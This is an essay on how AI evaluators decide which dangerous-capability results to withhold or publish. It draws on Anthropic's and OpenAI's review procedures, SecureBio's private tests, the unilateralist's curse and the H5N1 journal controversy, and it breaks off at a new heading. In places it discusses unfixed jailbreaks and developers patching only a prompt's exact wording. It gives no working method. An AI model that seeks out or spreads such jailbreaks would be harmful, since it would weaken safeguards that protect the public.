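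In biology, delaying publication for a set time is a poor substitute for waiting until a fix or safeguard exists, because the passage of 12 months alone doesn't make a correct answer less useful to an attacker. A fixed date makes sense for reviewing the decision to withhold details, because by then someone might have published the same information or shown that it was wrong.

Models with public weights are another hard case, because updates don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. An evaluator that waits until every copy is safe will never publish, and after a 12-month delay the old copies would still have the flaw.

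A delay could still reduce the harm. After a year, many users may have moved to newer models, and attackers may have better options than the old one. If the old model is dangerous mainly because it can find flaws in certain software, the vendors could use the time to patch that software. Before publishing the jailbreak, the evaluator should check whether it also works on the newer models, since if it does, it is dangerous however old the first model is.

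### Who decides that the problem is fixed

Even in software, people disagree about when a flaw is fixed. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero often needed several exchanges with a vendor to agree on this. Vendors have also begun to use fixes other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. Project Zero now finds so many flaws that these negotiations were becoming unmanageable. This is one reason it no longer makes the publication date depend on a fix. It still plans to tell the public whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

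Under its reward programme, Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after it fixes the flaw. The rule doesn't provide for automatic publication if Google never fixes the flaw, and Google decides whether its own product is fixed.

An AI developer in the same position may want to declare a problem fixed to reassure customers, or treat it as unresolved to keep an embarrassing report private. The evaluator can usually better judge whether the problem is fixed, provided it can test the model again.

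The evaluator also needs to define in advance what counts as a fix. Suppose a jailbreak works in 60 out of 100 attempts. The developer blocks the exact wording, but a reworded version still works in 30. The developer could call this a fix because the original prompt no longer works, but the evaluator could reasonably disagree. They can avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand on how many new variations the evaluator will try and how many may succeed.

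### Preventing a permanent delay

A firm publication date is the strongest protection against endless delay, but it is suitable only when publishing an unfixed problem would be tolerable. Anthropic's late findings also show that a company can miss a deadline it set for itself. Other people are more likely to notice a missed deadline if they know that an unpublished finding exists. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would tell the public about a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice includes the deadline but not the technical details, and Project Zero argues that an attacker learns little from hearing that a large piece of software has a flaw.

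An outside party can also help when the people responsible for a fix don't respond. If a software maintainer ignores Anthropic's report for 15 days, Anthropic aims to refer it to an external vulnerability coordinator and publish when the deadline passes. Evaluators have no equally obvious place to refer a dangerous biology answer, because the defence might depend on drug companies, DNA suppliers and several government agencies.

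For findings that may never be safe to publish, an evaluator could commit to a review date. It might post a public notice such as "We are withholding one finding about biology and will review this decision in 12 months." At each review, the evaluator would state whether it was still withholding the finding and what kind of change would allow publication. The notice would have to leave out the name of agent X and the stage involved.

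## Who reviews a report before it is published

A review date is useful only if someone is assigned to do the review, and someone must also decide what to withhold in the first place. Anthropic has published the steps for one kind of report. OpenAI and the UK's institute have described omissions without saying who chose them.

### Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's safety framework, and its July 2026 version explains how the company prepares a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to discuss the dangers of all its public models together. The steps are:

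1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, read the draft and the comments and approve the report.
4. They send the report, the internal comments and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

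The board and the trust normally see the report after it is approved. They have to approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

The colleagues in the second step check whether the report contains enough evidence, not whether it contains too much. Anthropic lists four reasons for removing material from the public version, and says there may be others: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It does not say who chooses each redaction. The chief executive and the officer approve the whole report, so they are presumably responsible, but a biologist or a lawyer may make the choice in practice.

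Anthropic has become more specific about redactions. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to publish key materials "with sensitive information removed". It now has to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Readers can therefore tell whether a detail was removed or never written down, but they can't confirm from a label such as "public safety" that the missing passage was dangerous.

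Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. Until July 2026, the company promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information was both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The remaining staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions.

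An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A company following this rule could remove most of the evidence about biological weapons without needing an outside review, as long as its models were below that threshold. The trust can still request one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

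Anthropic wrote these steps for Risk Reports. It publishes its system cards separately, and most of the biology results discussed earlier came from those.

### OpenAI's framework and its 2024 biology study

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revised framework also gave clearer guidance on disclosure. But choosing a model's safeguards is a different decision from choosing which test questions to print, so different people may make them.

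OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

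OpenAI withheld the full list of tasks and the grading rubric, citing information hazards. It published one sample task, a few examples of what graders looked for, a model answer with grey bars over part of the text, and detailed statistics. Readers could therefore check the analysis but not the difficulty of most of the tasks.

The company did not say who decided which details to leave out. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the rubric, and its experts graded the answers. Participants consented through a process run by the consultancy's ethics board. Such boards exist mainly to protect study participants, so the board's involvement doesn't show that anyone independent reviewed the published text.

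OpenAI withheld the rubric even though it found that a quick internet search could turn up step-by-step instructions for creating biological threats. Its training for participants suggests why, since the trainers warned them that information from the study could help an attacker even if it came from public sources. Experts had selected and organised that information, which made the rubric an attention hazard. Another biologist might have thought that some of the rubric was too familiar to need hiding, but readers don't know whether anybody said so.

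OpenAI made several important decisions before there was a draft to review. It used a different biological agent and process for each task, so that no participant could combine the answers into one plan. It also limited the trial to 100 people, partly to reduce the number who learned about creating threats. With so few participants, the trial could detect only large effects. A reviewer who first saw the finished report would have been too late to add participants, though they could still have restored missing text.

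### Classified nuclear tests

A developer has less control over what it publishes about nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it, and the definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. A model's answer could in principle be restricted even if the model learned everything from public documents.

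The government also has knowledge that the company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors can be particularly helpful in classified areas, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for such knowledge when it built the filter for nuclear conversations described earlier.

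Suppose the agency tests a model and finds that one of its answers about component Y is correct. An official may be unable to tell the developer's staff which one, because confirming it would reveal a secret. The staff might learn only that they should block the subject. They could then neither write a full public account nor judge whether the agency was being too cautious. The developer can publish less than the agency allows, but not more.

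Under this arrangement, a company can't classify a result just because it is embarrassing, which removes one reason for suspicion. But the arrangement also makes outside checking harder. Anthropic promises to give its outside reviewers nearly everything in a Risk Report, with an exception for material it can't legally share. A reviewer without a security clearance would have to take the classified part on trust.

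### SecureBio's reviewers and private tests

SecureBio, the independent evaluator that wrote the BioTIER list of dangerous prompts, checks material against that list and may also consult people from universities, civil society and governments. The model's developer also reads the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and the final text.

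Consulting people from several sectors makes it more likely that someone will notice a hazard or object to an unnecessary cut. But because SecureBio can rely on its list alone, it doesn't have to consult anyone about a particular passage. It also doesn't name its advisers or explain what it does when they disagree, so readers can't tell whether any of them objected to an omission.

SecureBio withholds some material from developers as well as the public. For each evaluation, it keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the others. It puts canary strings (distinctive, searchable text) into its tests to help detect leaks. When it runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't hand over the solutions or scoring information.

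SecureBio reports only overall scores so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. In the earlier five-stage example, a developer might learn that its model scored 62% overall but not that it scored 5% on stage E. A developer that suspects some questions are faulty therefore has little information to check them with. The lack of detail could also make safeguards harder to design, which is why ISED would let developers see more than the public.

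Keeping a test private is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that existing methods do too little to protect evaluators' private material. SecureBio forbids developers from training on any part of its tests. It says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke that agreement, but it doesn't describe those procedures.

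### RAND's quality checks

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, reviews its reports for quality before publishing them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether AI agents could choose and operate specialised biology software. They wrote 61 questions about choosing software and asked each one in two formats. They published the standard wording of the prompts, with "[biological task]" in place of the subject, but withheld the questions.

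RAND said it withheld the questions to keep the test reliable and valid for future use, which is a concern about contamination. But 29 of the questions described biological design goals that carried some risk, so there could also have been a safety reason to withhold those. If so, they would still be unsafe to publish after RAND stopped using the test.

Lee and colleagues thank three people for quality assurance, two for peer review and another for reviewing the evaluation. RAND says its quality assurance, screening for conflicts of interest and openness about funding ensure that every study is objective and nonpartisan. Its funders have no influence over the findings. These measures protect well against bias, but a reviewer could find a study accurate and fair without considering whether a paragraph would help an attacker.

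### Government institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models by its first anniversary. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it said it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. It did not explain who decides what is sensitive, whether developers see a draft, or whether anyone can appeal. "Sensitive" could refer to a weapons hazard, a trade secret or a national security matter, and a different official might be responsible for each.

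Governments have also tried to agree on common rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But in February 2026 they still listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They thought the tension between sharing and withholding details would matter less in tests of harmless abilities.

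The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document has sections on choosing a test, running it and fixing errors, but none on reporting. It also excludes human uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards, both of which often produce hazardous details.

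The ISED guidance discussed earlier was the Canadian institute's answer to the open question. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced it that month as one of several posts by individual members. ISED explains what evaluators should withhold and from whom, but it leaves the decision to the evaluators and doesn't ask them to get a second opinion.

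ISED refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for good practice in disclosing results. It also recommends report templates and links to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A template can make an omission easier to notice because an unfilled field leaves a visible gap, but someone still has to decide which fields to leave blank. The network's members have not agreed on how flexible templates should be.

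Institutes also have to decide what to tell one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case. Fixed categories would settle the easy cases in advance, but each institute would still need someone with the authority to decide the rest, and two institutes could reach different decisions about the same finding.

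### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups have the same dangerous information, any one of them can make it public. Groups that test the same public model may well find the same weakness. Even if each group reviews its own report carefully, a mistake by one of them will release the information.

Suppose ten groups independently discover a detail that really is dangerous. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and any group that judges it safe will publish it. The chance that a particular group gets it right is 95%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is:

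1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With twenty groups, the chance rises to about 64%. This can happen even if no group is reckless. The group that publishes tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and its misjudgment determines the outcome for all of them. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

The usual remedy is for the groups to decide together. An evaluator who thinks a detail is safe might show it privately to other evaluators and learn that they all found it too and chose to withhold it, which is evidence that the first evaluator has missed something. If nine other teams have not published a detail, an evaluator should be more cautious about being the first to do so, provided the other teams considered publishing it.

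The 40% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same adviser, they will usually be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication stays close to 5%. For real groups, the chance is probably somewhere between 5% and 40%, since few people are experts in both AI and biological weapons and many of them know each other.

### Why a shared veto favours secrecy

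Giving every group a veto would nearly eliminate the danger in this example, because all ten would have to make the same mistake. But if each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless detail dangerous, the chance that at least one group blocks it is again about 40%.

Other voting rules produce a better balance. The table assumes ten independent groups, each with a 5% chance of misjudging a detail in either direction.

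| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous detail | Chance of withholding a safe detail |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can publish | 40% | Almost zero |
| Any one group can block | Almost zero | 40% |
| Any two groups can block | Almost zero | 9% |
| Six groups must agree to publish | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |

A majority vote looks almost perfect here only because the groups make independent mistakes. If they share an adviser who has missed the danger, they will all vote to publish. A majority can also be wrong when one group knows something the others don't. For instance, it might have read an unpublished report that supplies the missing step. That group needs a chance to explain its objection before the vote, perhaps without revealing the report.

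Supporters of a veto can reply that the two mistakes are not equally bad, because the groups can't take back a published detail. This is a strong argument for blocking a working recipe, but a weaker one for blocking an ordinary test method that other researchers need, because a mistaken veto can last a long time if nobody has a reason to revisit it.

A veto would do less harm if it expired. The objecting group could explain its reason to the other reviewers and renew the objection after a year. If it didn't, the detail could be published. The groups could also limit vetoes to correct answers, rubrics and working jailbreaks, so that one cautious member couldn't keep a score or a sample size out of the report.

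Evaluators who review reports together can vote to withhold a detail, but a team outside the group that finds the same detail can still publish it. Shared review therefore works best when most of the capable evaluators take part. If only a few do, they could face the drawbacks of secrecy without preventing publication.

Review also exposes hazardous material to more people. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a passage. The chance of a leak is then about 0.5% with five readers and about 18% with 200. The exact risk is unknowable, but concern about leaks led OpenAI to limit its trial and Anthropic to restrict its full reports. Reviewers can often start with a description, such as "a 400-word rubric for stage C of making agent X", and ask for the passage only if the description isn't enough.

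### When a developer reviews a report about itself

A developer has good reasons to read a report about its own model before publication. It may know that a jailbreak still works, that a quoted prompt reveals a trade secret, or that the evaluator tested an old version. An evaluator who refuses to show the developer a draft could publish a serious mistake.

But the developer also benefits when a damaging result is left out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and make the final decision on whether to develop and release the models it covers. The people who most want to launch a model may therefore have a say in how the public learns about its dangers. Even if they are honest, they could find it easier to believe that a damaging number is hazardous to publish than that a flattering one is.

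Suppose a draft report says that a model's safeguards failed on 30% of requests about stage A, and the developer asks the evaluator to remove the figure because it would attract attackers. The evaluator could ask whether the developer would also want to remove a figure of 0%. If not, the request depends on the result, and someone other than the developer should judge whether the danger justifies the cut. The developer may still be acting in good faith, because a high failure rate can attract attackers.

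Independent evaluators have interests too. An alarming result can bring an evaluator publicity, so the evaluator may underestimate the risk of publishing it. An evaluator who hopes to test the company's next model may be reluctant to argue over a redaction. SecureBio accepts payment from some companies to cover its testing costs, but it discloses the funding and never makes it depend on the results. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

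The developer can identify its trade secrets and any factual errors in the report, while a biologist with no stake in the model can judge whether a passage would help someone make a weapon. If the developer asks for a cut on safety grounds, it should have to convince the biologist. The evaluator can then record the reason for each redaction, so that readers don't mistake a cut that protects a trade secret for one that protects the public.

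## Journals, conferences and academic authors

Academics who want to publish in a scientific journal have to satisfy an editor, who can ask for changes or refuse the paper, whereas an AI developer that publishes its own system card can overrule any outsider who comments on the draft. In 2003, editors of life-science journals agreed on guidelines for handling dangerous papers, so they have a much longer record of such decisions than AI evaluators do.

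### The editors' statement of 2003

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the chair of a US Defense Department task force called for procedures to vet, classify or otherwise restrict biological research. A 2002 law then required federal agencies to safeguard certain sensitive but unclassified information, and scientists feared that officials would apply it to basic science. Many thought biologists should act before someone else imposed rules on them. In early 2003, an informal group of 32 journal editors, most of them based in the US, agreed on voluntary guidelines (Rappert 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

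Under the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), an editor may occasionally conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society. The authors should then modify the paper, or the journal should not publish it. The signatories included the editors of *Nature* and of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). *PNAS* printed the statement under the heading *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (2003), which suggests the editors were reluctant to censor.

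Journals and authors had to act voluntarily because the US government had left itself little power over unclassified research. A 1985 presidential directive bars it from restricting reports of federally funded research unless the work is classified or a statute allows the restriction. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes the result as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. Classifying a paper is rarely practical once scientists have done the work in an ordinary university laboratory, so any compromise depends on the authors and the editor.

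### How a journal screens a paper

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the most thorough procedures. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals handle a manuscript:

1. Software searches the text for worrying words and phrases, including the names of agents on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. Separately, a person goes through a set of questions about how someone could misuse the work.
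3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the paper.
4. The editor-in-chief may also send it to a committee that includes current and former members of NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board.

The two initial checks catch different problems. Software will find the name of a listed pathogen on page 30, but only a person who knows enough about the subject can tell whether the paper explains how to make the pathogen more dangerous or how to vaccinate against it.

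Other editors have relied more on authors. According to Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, an account of a January 2011 NSABB meeting, *Science* and *PNAS* asked authors to declare whether their work might be dual-use research of concern, meaning research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The editors could then consult security experts. This works only if authors recognise the problem. The Stanford biologist Tim Stearns told a National Academies committee that few of his colleagues knew about NSABB or its concerns, and that a researcher could have a very successful career without ever dealing with the issue.

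Springer, which belongs to the same company as *Nature*, has a broader policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern*. The policy mentions nuclear and chemical threats as well as biological ones. Springer's editors may ask experts for advice or send a paper for a separate peer review that covers only the risk of misuse. Springer declines to publish when the risk outweighs the benefit, though it expects to refuse an otherwise acceptable paper only very rarely. It may also correct, retract or remove a paper after publication.

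An editor with a hazardous paper can publish it unchanged, cut the harmful details, publish it with a commentary, or reject it. In 2005, *PNAS* published a commentary alongside a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply. A commentary can explain why the journal published the work and how to defend against the threat, but it leaves the hazardous details in place and may draw more attention to them.

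Procedures like ASM's were once unusual. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey in which David Resnik and his colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had reviewed such a paper without having heard the term "dual use". Another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. A more recent comparison of leading journals found that about half of those in the life sciences had relevant policies, but only 22% of those in AI did. The life-science figures don't establish that such policies have become more common, because leading journals are more likely than randomly chosen ones to have written policies of every kind.

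### How many papers editors flag or refuse

| Journals | Period | Papers considered | Sent for extra scrutiny | Refused because of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | None |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 | None |
| *Nature* | 2015 and 2016 | Not published | 6 | None |

The figures in the first two rows come from Rappert, and Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, gave the third to the National Academies committee. ASM's editors sent about one paper in 5,300 for extra review, and the Nature group identified about one in 2,600 as having dual-use potential. Gordon and colleagues add that, as of 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a paper over such concerns, although it had published some alongside editorials.

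Refusals do happen elsewhere. In 2015 ASM's editors cited a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Nightingale replied in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* that one editor had told an international meeting in 2008 about two refusals. In one case, the editor rejected the paper because the author would not make the changes she wanted, and another journal published it.

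That refusal kept the information out of one journal but not away from the public. An author can keep submitting a paper until an editor accepts it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to editors as well as evaluators. The editors who met in 2011 discussed whether to warn each other about rejected papers, and left this to be decided case by case. They almost unanimously thought a single policy for all journals would be problematic.

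The low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors don't recognise them. Rappert finds the numbers remarkable because the US had increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to cause concern. Funders also found few such cases. Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, identified only two grant applications as open to misuse, and it turned down both because the science was not good enough.

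The screening may miss hazardous papers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who helped write ASM's account of its procedure, told the National Academies committee that neither reviewers nor editors have the training to identify dangerous research. Journals could test this by asking specialists to read a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. If they found several hazardous ones, the low rate of flagging would be evidence of poor screening.

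The absence of refusals also doesn't prove that editors would never refuse a paper. If the Nature group's editors were inclined to refuse one flagged paper in ten, they would still have had about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 28. The record does show that editors who look closely at a paper usually decide to publish it.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to redact a paper began in late 2011, in the H5N1 bird flu case that Lewis and colleagues discussed. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted a similar one to *Nature*. In both studies the altered virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

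US officials asked NSABB for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority to stop the papers or demand changes. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to say more about the public health benefits and their laboratory precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the recommendations on to the authors and editors.

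The US government said it was working on a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, such as researchers who monitor flu. Everyone else would read redacted versions.

Meanwhile, a group of 40 flu researchers began a moratorium that lasted a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard unpublished information about the experiments. They concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full once there was a plan for explaining the work to the public.

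### Why nobody could share the missing details

The access plan failed because no one could run it. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the information, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. An American official could decide which American scientists to trust, but had no obvious right to decide which Indonesian or Egyptian scientists could read a Dutch laboratory's results.

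Campbell later listed the practical problems for the National Academies committee. Someone has to hold the withheld data, set the criteria for seeing it, and decide how to deliver it. A university or public health laboratory that receives the data then has to keep it confidential, although such places have many staff and visitors and are used to sharing results. Campbell thought these problems made selective distribution practically infeasible.

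Export law created another difficulty. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that American rules generally exempt fundamental research that scientists share openly. If researchers voluntarily accept limits on who can see their results, they may lose that exemption. The consequences are odd:

- A scientist who publishes every mutation can free the information from the Commerce Department's export controls, however dangerous it is.
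- A scientist who withholds the mutations and sends them only to a trusted foreign laboratory may be exporting controlled information.

The second scientist is being more careful but faces the greater legal risk. Anyone planning to give foreign researchers access to withheld material therefore needs legal advice before cutting details from the paper.

### The board changes its mind

On 29 and 30 March 2012, NSABB met to consider revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously recommended publishing all of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, but still wanted some revisions.

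dvm360's *Avian flu studies are fit to print, says US biosecurity board* summarises the board's two reasons. First, the revised data did not appear to contain information that would immediately let someone endanger public health or national security. Second, new evidence had strengthened the view that knowing about specific mutations could improve international flu monitoring. The board added that preparing for a pandemic depends on cooperation between countries, which depends on sharing information freely.

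These reasons don't show that the board was wrong in December. By March it had read new versions of both papers, revised to clarify their results, and six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The failure of the access plan was not one of the two reasons, but it must have made redaction less attractive. In December the members could imagine giving flu specialists the complete paper and the public a redacted one, but by March they had to assume that anything withheld from the public would not reach the specialists either.

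The second reason also made the papers very hard to edit. Their benefit and danger both came from the list of mutations, so an editor could not remove the danger and keep the benefit. An evaluator can sometimes do that by changing a pathogen's name to "agent X".

In April the director of the National Institutes of Health and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice to publish. But CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers eventually appeared in full.

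### Editors' preference for publishing everything

In 2012 the editors of *Nature* decided that, as a general policy, they would not redact key findings or give them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the editor-in-chief, thought a scheme for selective access would be difficult to run. He also argued that other scientists can't repeat an experiment if the paper leaves out important data or methods, so mistakes may survive longer. And he worried that young scientists would avoid a field in which they might not be able to publish their work and get credit for it.

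Editors elsewhere have also mostly chosen to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, the alteration of two kinds of bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. Each ended with a decision to publish. Editors have usually asked for more information about safety precautions and often added an editorial.

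The main exception to publishing in full was a 2013 paper on botulinum toxin, whose authors withheld a gene sequence. The journal had to waive its rule that authors must make such sequences available. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier life-science paper published with redactions for security reasons.

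AI evaluators can't simply adopt the *Nature* policy. Redacting a method from a biology paper may remove its main contribution, whereas the main contribution of a dangerous capability evaluation is usually a finding about a model, such as that it outperforms most experts at stage A, which readers can understand without seeing the correct answers. But Campbell's point about repeating the work still applies, because outsiders can't rerun a test without its questions.

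### Applying the journals' methods to AI research

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that people testing AI models should learn from biologists' experience, including the shortcomings of earlier rules. One shortcoming was a reliance on lists of pathogens, which can miss new threats and give people a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to concentrate on what a model enables someone to do, such as making a virus more transmissible, and to give priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic.

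Their argument is about which abilities to test, but it also applies to screening papers. If an evaluator's report explained in detail how a model solved stage A but called the pathogen "agent X" throughout, a search for listed pathogens would find nothing, even if a specialist could recognise the agent and use the method. The same search would flag a harmless report that mentions anthrax once in its introduction. An editor screening AI papers would need to consider what each paper could enable a reader to do.

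AI evaluations may also escape the checks that come before a journal's. Someone questioning a chatbot doesn't have to deal with safety committees, as a laboratory working with a dangerous virus does. Imperiale and his colleague David Relman made this point about the milk-supply paper, a purely theoretical study. They thought it was typical of a growing kind of research, done with data by people who are unfamiliar with the history of biosafety rules and work outside the places where oversight normally happens.

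The US policies of 2012 and 2014 would not have applied to such work, because they covered only certain government-funded experiments with 15 listed agents or toxins. In 2024 the White House science office recommended oversight of computer models that could help design new biological agents. This is closer to the subject, but it concerns building and using models and gives academics no guidance on which test questions to publish.

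Academic authors have made their own decisions about what to leave out. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material from the WMDP benchmark so that anyone could use it, while SecureBio kept difficult practical problems in its Virology Capabilities Test and restricted access to the whole test. Anyone can therefore check a published WMDP score, but most readers of a virology score have to trust the people who ran the test. Other authors publish a warning with their results. Pannu and colleagues cite one such paper, on AI systems that carry out chemistry research. Its authors added a supplement on security and called for safeguards against misuse.

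SecureBio's arrangement has a better chance of working than the plan for the bird flu papers, as Campbell's questions show.

| Question | Bird flu papers | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the withheld material? | Two research teams in different countries | SecureBio |
| Who may see it? | People with a "legitimate need", which nobody defined in a workable way | AI safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
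| Who decides? | No authority was able and willing | SecureBio |
| How does it stay confidential? | Nobody found an answer | SecureBio bans training on its tests and uses searchable text to help detect leaks |

The virology test has one owner, who planned to restrict it from the start, and the people who need it are mostly professionals testing AI models. The bird flu mutations, by contrast, mattered to health workers in many countries, and the authors had expected to publish them. Confidentiality remains the weakest part of SecureBio's arrangement, because a leak can't be undone even if searchable text reveals it.

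### Conferences, preprints and company reports

Even perfect journal screening would miss many disclosures. The editors acknowledged in 2003 that scientists also share results at seminars, at meetings and online. The gap is bigger in AI, where researchers present much of their work at conferences.

A conference also has less time to deal with a hazardous paper. NSABB first considered the bird flu papers in October 2011 and reached its final position at the end of March, more than five months later. A journal editor can wait that long, but conference organisers must choose papers by a fixed date, so they may have to reject a paper whose risks they haven't resolved or accept it before anyone has finished checking. Authors who expect a problem should get advice before they submit, and agree on what they will withhold from the slides and poster as well as from the paper.

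Many researchers post their papers as preprints before peer review. Inder Verma of *PNAS* asked the National Academies committee what editors should do when hazardous material they receive is already on a preprint server. Cutting a paragraph from the journal's version then achieves very little, and the editor can only decide whether to publish the work again with the journal's endorsement.

*Preprinting Microbiology* argued that preprint servers should screen for dual-use research much as microbiology journals do. *The Story behind the Science* describes a "do no harm" policy under which bioRxiv and medRxiv, two large servers for biology and medicine, decline papers that might jeopardise public health measures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they also excluded studies that proposed treatments based purely on computer predictions. These decisions show that a server can refuse a category of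 papers without reviewing each one in depth. But the staff were mainly worried about unreliable claims, whereas the most hazardous evaluation results are dangerous because they are correct.

Most reports of dangerous capability evaluations are published as preprints or on a company's website, so no journal editor sees them before the public does. A developer has its own reviewers, but an academic working alone may have no specialist to ask.

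Biologists have had a similar problem. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) found no established way for journal editors and privately funded researchers to get advice from US government experts on a worrying manuscript. Carrie Wolinetz, an official at the National Institutes of Health, said that a concerned scientist could email her agency, which might pass the manuscript to internal committees and eventually to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. She thought such cases would be too rare to justify a formal procedure.

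The editors did not want to be the only people checking for danger. Nightingale reports that at the 2008 meeting they asked for review throughout a project, beginning when scientists apply for funding. By September 2015, US institutions had to screen research proposals involving the 15 listed agents. Early review like this would suit AI evaluations because it doesn't depend on where the authors publish. A university or funder could ask for a plan stating which questions and answers the team will withhold, who will hold them, and who may ask to see them.

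## Outside checks on what has been redacted

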